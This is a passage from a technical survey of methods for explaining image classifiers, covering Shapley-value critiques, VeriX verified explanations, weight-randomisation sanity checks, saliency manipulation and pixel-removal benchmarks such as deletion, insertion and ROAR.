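A defender could point to the signs. Pixel 1 has a positive value, which marks it as evidence for an output of 1, and the classifier did not output 1. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that pixel 1 has no part in changing the answer either. They also went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with all 16 inputs for each, and found many cases that signs cannot explain:

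| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions (%) |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign | 11.65 |
| A relevant feature gets zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.90 |

These shares overstate how often the problem affects a single decision. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.72 per cent of the functions, but in only about 10 per cent of the individual cases. An irrelevant feature ranks first in fewer than 2 cases in 1,000. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features, so having 784 pixels does not rule them out. But the proof does not show how often they occur in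 trained digit networks, and the count treats every combination of pixels as equally likely, which is far from true of handwriting.

The first row of the table shows that irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values in almost every function, so Shapley values and relevance are probably measuring different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees the answer, while Shapley values concern what moves the average output. The critics have shown that a large Shapley value does not prove that a feature is relevant. Marques-Silva and Huang go further and call the values "fundamentally flawed", but that follows only if an explanation ought to measure relevance.

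The critics themselves have since moved towards repair. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the quantity being averaged and not Shapley's formula. Their example has two features and the outputs

$$f(0,0) = -0.5, \quad f(0,1) = 1.5, \quad f(1,0) = f(1,1) = 1.$$

For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone determines the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Yet feature 1 has a SHAP score of 0, and feature 2 has a score of 1/4. Revealing feature 1 raises the average output by 1/4 if feature 2 is hidden and lowers it by 1/4 if feature 2 is already revealed, so the two effects cancel.

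The repair gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and applies Shapley's formula as usual. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the four-pixel example, pixels 2, 3 and 4 get 1/3 each and pixel 1 gets 0. However, Létoffé and colleagues prove that the corrected scores are NP-hard to compute even for some simple families of classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that this difficulty is unavoidable, because even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for very simple classifiers.

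Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP program on whether the model's answer stays the same, instead of on the model's output. On six small decision trees, the usual program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified one never did. But this version does not fix the original example. When a classifier outputs only 0 and 1, the change at most reverses the signs of the exact values, so pixel 1 would still come first.

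*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to models that predict a quantity instead of a class. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) still argue, in *The Explanation Game*, for keeping Shapley values and changing the definition of SHAP scores, a much milder position than the refutation announced two years earlier.

### VeriX

Sufficient sets can also serve directly as explanations. The sets that Carter and colleagues look for are sufficient only when the remaining pixels take their average values. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, want a set that works for every possible filling of the rest, provided no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. If $A$ is the explanation and $x$ the image, then for every image $x'$

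$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \;\text{ and }\; |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{same class}.$$

There are infinitely many such images, so no amount of sampling could establish this. VeriX relies on a verifier, a program that either proves that a network's answer stays the same throughout a given range of inputs or finds an input that changes it. The procedure is as follows:

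1. Invert the brightness of each pixel in turn, record how much the network's confidence drops, and put the pixels in order from least to most sensitive.
2. Take the next pixel. Let it vary by up to $\varepsilon$, together with all the pixels set free so far, and hold the others fixed.
3. Ask the verifier whether the class can change. If it proves that the class cannot, the pixel joins the free ones.
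4. If the verifier finds an image with a different class, the pixel goes into the explanation, and the program keeps that image as a counterexample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no pixels are left.

Changing the free pixels within the allowed range cannot change the class, because the verifier proved this each time the set of free pixels grew. If every check ends in a proof or a counterexample, no pixel in the explanation can be dropped, because the verifier found a counterexample for each one.

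Suppose a two-pixel classifier outputs "stroke" when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, and the image is (1, 1). With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the first pixel can be left free to change by up to $\varepsilon$, because the sum stays at 1.6 or more. Freeing the second as well could bring the sum down to 1.2, so the explanation consists of the second pixel alone. If the second pixel were tested first, the explanation would be the first pixel alone, although the classifier treats the two alike. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the explanation contains both pixels, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it is empty. A pixel outside the explanation can therefore still affect the classifier's output. The guarantee applies only to the free pixels as a group and to one value of $\varepsilon$.

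Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units each and 92.26 per cent accuracy, slightly less than a good linear classifier achieves. They compared VeriX with LIME and with Anchors, which looks for image segments that are almost sufficient to determine the prediction.

| Method | Average size (pixels) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 180.6 | 174.8 |
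| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.5 |
| VeriX, least sensitive first, with a quicker verifier that may give up | 330.8 | 106.1 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 |

The VeriX figures cover changes of up to 5 per cent, which a person would hardly see. Even for changes this small, VeriX has to hold almost a quarter of the image fixed. For one image of a 0, the explanation was empty when changes were limited to 1 per cent, because no change that small could alter the classifier's answer. Wu and colleagues admit that choosing this limit, $\varepsilon$, is difficult, and suggest colouring each pixel by the size of change at which it enters the explanation.

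They also overlaid other digits on the pixels outside each Anchors explanation. Only 37 of 100 explanations held through all 1,000 changes made to each image, so "almost sufficient" explanations can fail quite often. The comparison with VeriX is not entirely fair, because overlaying a digit can turn a black pixel white, and VeriX's guarantee at 5 per cent does not cover such a change.

The most interesting finding for digits is that the explanations contain many background pixels. In Wu and colleagues' example of a 2, certain black pixels on the left and in the middle have to stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3. For a 1, they show which pixels had counterexamples that the network classified as 8, 5 or 2. Methods with a black baseline give all these pixels an attribution of zero. The counterexamples prove that the network's answer depends on them, at least in combination with the free pixels,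 but not that the network uses gaps to recognise digits as a person would. In the fully connected network the background pixels were scattered, and some may just be places where an adversarial pattern can change the answer. The explanations for convolutional networks were less scattered.

### Guarantees for larger networks

VeriX needs 784 proofs for one digit, one per pixel, and each is an NP-complete problem if the network is built from ReLUs. Explaining one image with changes of up to 3 per cent took 4,957 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for a small convolutional network with four filters in each of two layers. For a convolutional network with 50,960 ReLUs, Wu and colleagues used a quicker verifier, which took about half an hour. If that verifier cannot decide whether a pixel matters, VeriX includes the pixel in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be much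 larger than necessary.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain the predictions of an MNIST network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs. For changes of up to 25 per cent, the standard explanation for one image covered so much of the digit that they considered it meaningless. They therefore separate the pixels with a known counterexample from those on which the verifier ran out of time. They also let the undecided pixels vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same image, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change to the digit. However, the network comes from research on training networks to be provably robust, and an ordinary network of the same size may be harder to verify.

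Other groups try to avoid checking one pixel at a time on the full network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it where necessary. In *FAME* (2026), Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues calculate bounds on the outputs for a whole range of images at once and use them to discard irrelevant pixels, so the result no longer depends on the order in which pixels are checked. They report smaller explanations and shorter run times than VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, on medium-sized and large networks. They also estimate how far each explanation could be from a minimal one.

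Some researchers replace the set of pixels with a logical formula that describes a whole region of images that the network classifies the same way. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) takes this approach, but its test of how run time grows with image size used two hidden layers of only 50 units, to limit time-outs. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes up to 200 units per layer, a size at which VeriX failed on most of the image tasks. The formula for a single decision can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, whereas all the weights of the small convolutional digit network described earlier would fit into about 140 kilobytes.

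## Tests that alter the network and watch the saliency map

Nobody has the correct saliency map for a trained network, so researchers cannot score a method by comparing its maps with correct ones. They can still detect some failures by altering the network in a known way and seeing how the map responds. A map that describes the network should change when what the network has learned changes, and stay the same when the network's behaviour is unchanged.

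### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the first demand in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test they replaced a network's trained weights with small random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and drew new maps after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged. In the other test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it does no better than guessing on test images.

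They trained two networks on the MNIST digits, a convolutional network that reached 99.2 per cent accuracy and a plain network that reached 98.7 per cent. They also trained both designs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In the tests that randomised the weights, they also used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs.

The main measure of similarity between maps was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by value and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. One version kept the signs of the attributions, and another used their absolute values. Maps for photographs were also compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

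The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as their maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. With shuffled labels, the guided map of a 0 changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, and a viewer could easily have accepted it. The guided maps were also virtually indistinguishable between a network that had learned to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and one with entirely random weights.

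This agrees with Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation roughly copies the image when the weights are random. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that several saliency methods produce pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness and involves no network at all. A tiny convolutional network shows how this can happen. Suppose it applies one 3 by 3 filter $w$ across the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

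$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_q a_{p-q}\,w_q,$$

where $q$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, counted from its centre, and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a region of uniform brightness the pattern of ons and offs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern differs, and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. A handwritten digit consists of little except edges, so this is a serious problem for anyone who judges digit maps by eye.

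Whether integrated gradients and gradient times input fail the test depends on the measure. The outline of the object stayed visible after many layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

### Black pixels inflate the correlation

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, had already replied to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and three colleagues, which compared only absolute values. Sundararajan co-invented integrated gradients, but the argument is easy to check independently.

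Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they all get an attribution of zero, whatever the weights are. In any two maps of the same digit, these pixels tie for the lowest rank, so the two orders agree about most of the image before the network comes into it. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the rank correlation is approximately

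$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

For $z = 0.5$ this gives 0.86, which fits Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, where the correlation was above 0.8. For $z = 0.8$ it gives 0.98, so two unrelated maps would look almost identical by this measure.

Sundararajan and Taly then compared integrated gradients for a trained digit network with those for randomised versions of it, averaging over 50 images:

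| How they compared the maps | Rank correlation after randomising |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, ink pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The remaining correlation of 0.4 also comes from the image. Integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the brightness of the pixel, which is the same in both maps. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors, the correlation was 0.42. The maps for the trained and randomised networks were therefore about as similar as two random maps made this way.

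This removes the high correlation, but the maps can still mislead a viewer. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can colour only the ink, so the map of a 7 has the shape of a 7 even when the network cannot recognise digits. Sundararajan and Taly suggest showing positive and negative attributions separately. In their pictures, the trained network's maps tend to highlight entire strokes, while the randomised network's maps show scattered bits of both signs. They concede that more work is needed on how people read such pictures, and they do not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy.

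Another option is to leave out the multiplication. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients with and without the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. On an Inception network, removing the factor almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. On MNIST with shuffled labels, the maps with the factor kept the digit's structure, while those without it looked random. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both versions. The version without the factor can serve as a check on the other but not replace it, because it does not satisfy completeness.

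### Digits that share the image with another shape

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the randomisation test is unfair on MNIST because each image contains only one object, which determines the label. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps could then be alike even when the method is working properly.

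They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to tell which images were damaged. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and left others unchanged. They trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify which shape, if any, had been added, each with 99 per cent accuracy. Both networks received the same kind of image, but a correct map should highlight the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

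Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the rectangle or circle for the second, and neither map looked like the one for a random network. The result was similar for pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

One clear case of this kind is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned, but it helps much less in explaining how a network classifies an ordinary digit. The guided map of a lone 7 is still nearly the same for a trained and an untrained network, so it cannot show which part of the 7 the trained network relies on. The experiments suggest that the method can pick out the right object, but they did not test whether it can pick out the right stroke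 within a digit. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, from a handful of examples.

They also conclude that if guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass on a suitable task, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

### What the similarity score rewards

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives two further reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

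First, noise gets an excellent score. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would therefore do about as well as any method could. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its being noisy.

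Second, randomising a network's top layers leaves its trained lower layers in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map gives that pixel zero both before and after the randomisation. The bottom two rows of the image are an extreme case in the small digit network described earlier, because they do not affect its output whatever its weights are.

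Large values in the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues considered a unit with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs, where every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. They proved that when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time. Regions with strong responses will therefore usually dominate the randomised network's output too, so an accurate map should keep some of its old shape. Networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, keep even more of the original pattern. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, many of its logits remained clearly correlated with the old ones.

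They had started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised weights, but much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred the pixels each method marked as important. They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether it does.

If a saliency map changes when the network is altered, it passes the test, but this is weak evidence that the map explains the network. Rearranging the pixels of a digit's gradient map in a fixed, arbitrary order would produce a map that still changes whenever the gradient does. That map would pass the test and be useless as an explanation. Failing is more informative, provided that the alteration changed what the network does with the image.

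### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. To reduce noise, their first version averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing networks. It also randomises the layers from the image upwards, so that no trained layers remain below the randomised ones. With these changes, the maps of gradient-based methods were more alike before and after randomisation, while guided backpropagation's similarity score barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network for photographs.

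The second version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions in a map into bins by size and calculates the entropy of the result,

$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random. If half the pixels are in one bin and half in another, and randomising spreads them evenly over four, the entropy doubles and the score is 1.

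A good map may not have to become more complex in this way. For digits, gradient times input also limits how far the entropy can rise, because it keeps all the black pixels in the same bin whatever the weights are.

Hedström and colleagues applied the entropy version of the test to ten methods, on LeNet networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and on two networks for photographs. No method ranked first in every setting. The rankings differed greatly from those in the original test, and guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. In some settings, a random map still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP by small margins.

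They also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results after tiny disturbances of the image or the weights, and different results after severe ones. For the MNIST network, the score averaged over four groups of saliency methods rose from 0.57 for the original test to 0.59 for the smoothed version and 0.68 for the entropy version, all well below the perfect score of 1.

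Every method they tried changed to some extent, so they concluded that all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass if the test is scored as yes or no. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for guided backpropagation, but with other networks and measures, and mostly by randomising from the top. If any change counts as a pass, the test hardly excludes anything. Nie and colleagues' proof, and the near-identical pictures guided backpropagation gives for trained and random networks, are better evidence against it on digits than a similarity score.

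### A shift that the network cancels

For the second demand, researchers need a change that leaves the network's behaviour alone. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the numbers that stand for brightness. Their first MNIST network received images with black as 0 and white as 1. For the second they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. They kept all the weights and adjusted only the biases of the first layer:

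$$b_2 = b_1 - \sum_i w_i m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the amount added to pixel $i$, here −1. The shift and the new bias cancel, every unit has the same value as before, and both networks give identical outputs for every digit. Each has three layers of 1,024 units and is 98.3 per cent accurate.

The stroke detector from earlier, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, becomes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ on the new scale. Two white pixels are now (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the output is still 1. The gradient is (1, 1) in both cases, but gradient times input drops from (1, 1) to (0, 0). On a whole digit, gradient times input assigns no credit to fully white ink and all of it to the background and the grey edges of the strokes.

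Kindermans and colleagues also added patterns instead of a uniform shift. One was a checkered box, and another was a hand-drawn cat. To get the cat into the map of a particular digit, they chose

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i} - x_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the value that the cat drawing should have at pixel $i$. Multiplying the new image by the gradient then gives exactly $s$. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible, and the biases cancelled the pattern as before.

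| Method | Uniform shift | Added pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Pattern appears |
| LRP | Different map | Pattern appears |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different map | Pattern appears |
| Integrated gradients, baseline set to the lowest pixel value | Same map | Pattern appears |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

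PatternAttribution, a method related to LRP, estimates from the training data how each unit's input normally varies, and this estimate compensates for the shift. SmoothGrad responds to the shift in the same way as the method it is applied to.

Integrated gradients has a good defence here. On the new scale, a baseline of zeros is an all-white image, so the two maps compare the digit with different baselines and should differ. The same problem arises when the cat is added to the images but not to the baseline. The formula uses only the difference between image and baseline and the gradients along the path between them, so adding the cat to both would leave the map unchanged. The mistake is to shift the images without the baseline. Gradient times input and LRP have no baseline to shift, so their maps depend on which brightness is numbered zero.

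Such shifts are common because programs often subtract the average brightness before training. Two people could get different maps from effectively the same digit network only because they prepared the images differently. Kindermans and colleagues point out that putting the data on a standard scale first would undo the shifts they tried, though not every possible transformation.

### Networks retrained to show a chosen map

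Retraining can also make a network's maps show whatever someone wants while hardly changing its answers. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this with three large ImageNet networks by adding a term to the usual training objective that rewarded misleading maps. Some of the retrained networks' maps highlighted the border of the picture. Other networks swapped the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in images that contained both. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, or by 1 point if a correct label among the top five guesses counts as right. The methods fooled included Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation test.

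Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, went further with digits. They took a convolutional MNIST network $g$ and trained a copy $\tilde g$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \|g(x) - \tilde g(x)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_x \|h_{\tilde g}(x) - h^t\|^2,$$

where $h_{\tilde g}(x)$ is the copy's saliency map for image $x$ and $h^t$ is a target map, in this case a drawing of the number 42. The first term keeps the outputs the same and the second makes every map look like the target. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

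The original network was 98.97 per cent accurate. The copies were 98.84 per cent accurate when the target was the gradient map, and 98.95 or 98.96 per cent accurate for gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. Their output probabilities stayed close to the original's, with an average squared difference of about 0.001. Yet on test digits not used in training, the copies' saliency maps showed the number 42.

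This is possible because real digits are a tiny part of all possible images. Suppose that the two pixels of the stroke detector always have the same brightness in real data, because every pen stroke covers both. Someone can then add a term that is zero on all real images:

$$\tilde f(x_1, x_2) = \max\big(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

At (1, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (11, −9), and the integrated gradients attributions change from (0.5, 0.5) to (5.5, −4.5). These attributions still add up to 1, so a completeness check would not detect the change. Exact Shapley values with hidden pixels set to black are also 5.5 and −4.5, so methods that don't use gradients can have the same problem.

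Anders and colleagues prove a general version for the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP with the ε-rule. They assume that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a space of $D$ pixels. Some network then agrees with the original everywhere on the surface, while the average squared difference between its map and the target is at most $d/D$, once the maps are suitably rescaled. They used 30 dimensions to approximate the surface around an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, so the bound would be about 0.04.

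Whether these maps are false depends on what they are meant to describe. The altered stroke detector is far more sensitive to the first pixel than the original. If the second pixel dims slightly to 0.9, the altered detector's output rises to 1.9, while the original's falls to 0.9. The gradient measures this sensitivity correctly, so it is faithful to what the network would do with images that never occur. But it is a bad guide to how the network tells real digits apart. Anders and colleagues' networks agree on digits but not on all possible images. If agreeing on digits means that two networks tell them apart in the same way, gradient methods cannot describe how, because they can give the two networks different maps.

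A dishonest developer could exploit this. Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank whose loan model relies on gender but whose maps suggest that only income and taxes count. Even in networks that nobody has manipulated, ordinary training never determines the gradient in directions in which the data do not vary, so those parts of the map are more or less accidental. Anders and colleagues think this is one source of the noise in gradient maps.

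To remedy this, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. For each digit they find similar training images, fit a flat 30-dimensional surface through them and project the gradient onto it. In the two-pixel example, the data vary only along the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the projection replaces both values with their average. The altered gradient (11, −9) becomes (1, 1), the same as the original. On real images, the projected maps of the original and retrained networks looked similar. The projected maps were also much harder to manipulate when they trained networks specifically for that purpose.

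The method needs a good estimate of how the data vary. Nearby training images were enough for MNIST, but Anders and colleagues had to train autoencoders for small colour photographs. The calculation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Projection also discards some information that a user might want. If two pixels in a stroke always brighten and darken together, they get the same value in the projected gradient even when the network uses only one of them.

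## Tests that remove the pixels an explanation marks as important

A saliency map implies a prediction about the image. If it marks the right pixels, removing them should lower the network's score for the class faster than removing other pixels would. Researchers can check this without touching the weights:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top few with a chosen value, such as black.
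3. Run the network on the altered image and record its score for the original class.
4. Repeat until every pixel has been replaced, and plot the scores against the share of pixels removed.
5. Compute the area under the curve and compare it with the area for a random order.

Schinagl and colleagues write the area as an average over all $N$ steps,

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

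where $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels and $p_c$ the probability of class $c$. Suppose the score is $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$ and all three pixels are white. Blacking them out in that order gives scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the area is 0.17. The reverse order gives 0.5, and random orders average 0.33.

The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, not the sizes of the attributions. For the two-pixel stroke detector, gradient times input gives (1, 1) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). The two methods score the same, although only the integrated gradients attributions add up to the output.

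### Pixel flipping on MNIST

Bach and colleagues ran an early version of the test in their paper on LRP. Their digit network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and was 99.2 per cent accurate. They scaled the images from −1 for background to 1 for ink, so multiplying a pixel by −1 "flips" it, erasing or adding ink. Because the background is not zero on this scale, LRP can assign relevance to it.

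When Bach and colleagues flipped the most relevant pixels first, the score for the correct digit, averaged over all ten digits, fell quickly, and the network eventually chose another digit. The score fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. When they flipped only background pixels with high relevance, the scores for 3s and 4s also fell quickly. They rightly conclude that a digit's relevance map should not be judged worse for highlighting pixels outside the digit. They concede that digits favour their method a little, because people and networks are more likely to agree about digits than about natural scenes.

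*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to photographs by altering whole regions instead of single pixels. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) summarised each curve by its area. On 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, altering the images in LRP's order lowered the score faster than altering them in random order.

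### Deletion and insertion

The best-known versions of the test come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced a saliency method of the same name. The method covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks under which the class keeps a high probability. To compare it with other methods, the paper defines two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion is the procedure above with a constant fill, and a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

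The insertion test uses a blurred canvas because a network may mistake an oval region restored to a plain canvas for a balloon, and blurring makes such errors less likely. The deletion test does not use blurring because a good network can fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. For insertion, it scored 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

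RISE performed best in both comparisons, but the two scores can conflict even for a simple network. Suppose an image has an upper and a lower stroke of two pixels each, and the network outputs 1 if either stroke is complete and 0 otherwise.

| Order of the pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both upper pixels, then both lower pixels | 0.50 | 0.75 |
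| One upper, one lower, then the other two | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The deletion test gives a better score to an order that breaks both strokes as soon as possible, while the insertion test gives a better score to one that completes a single stroke as soon as possible. Neither order explains the network better, because the network treats all four pixels alike.

Something similar happens with photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) divided images into grids of different sizes and found that finer maps improved deletion while coarser ones improved insertion. Its explanation is that RISE's spread-out maps suit insertion and its own method suits deletion. It prefers deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes the same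 argument and also introduces a method that trails RISE on insertion. The argument is reasonable, but it benefits both papers' own methods.

Curves with different shapes can also have the same area. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the score by far the fastest at first, but then the score levelled off. The method had put some important pixels near the top of its ranking and ranked the rest less well.

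### Damaged images and retraining

The main objection to all these tests, as to occlusion, is that the score may fall because the damaged image looks strange, not because the network has lost the evidence it was using. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

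They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they removed the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. If the method is good, accuracy should fall a long way. They tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level of removal and on all three collections. They also did no better than a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

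These results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one being explained. Suppose a digit network uses only the left edge of each stroke, and a faithful map marks that edge. Once that edge is removed, a new network can learn to use the right edge and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) make the same objection in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant pixels have been removed, so they measured it at several levels of removal.

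Their check on artificial data shows the problem with removing features without retraining the model. They generated examples with 16 features. All 16 shared the same random noise, but only four also carried information about the label. They then built the worst possible explanation of a linear model by ranking the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features in that order without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

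Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to such data depends on the uninformative features, because it uses them to subtract the shared noise from the others. That is why its accuracy fell when they were removed without retraining. ROAR correctly identified the features that carry information about the label, but the test without retraining came closer to showing which features the model used.

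### Holes that give away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another weakness of retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the removed pixels are filled with a constant colour, a new network can learn to recognise the shape of the removed region. For example, if a map marks exactly the strokes of a 7, filling them with grey leaves a grey 7 on a black background. Any retrained network could read it, so the map would score badly on ROAR. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks that saliency methods had produced for CIFAR-10, and it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for the full images.

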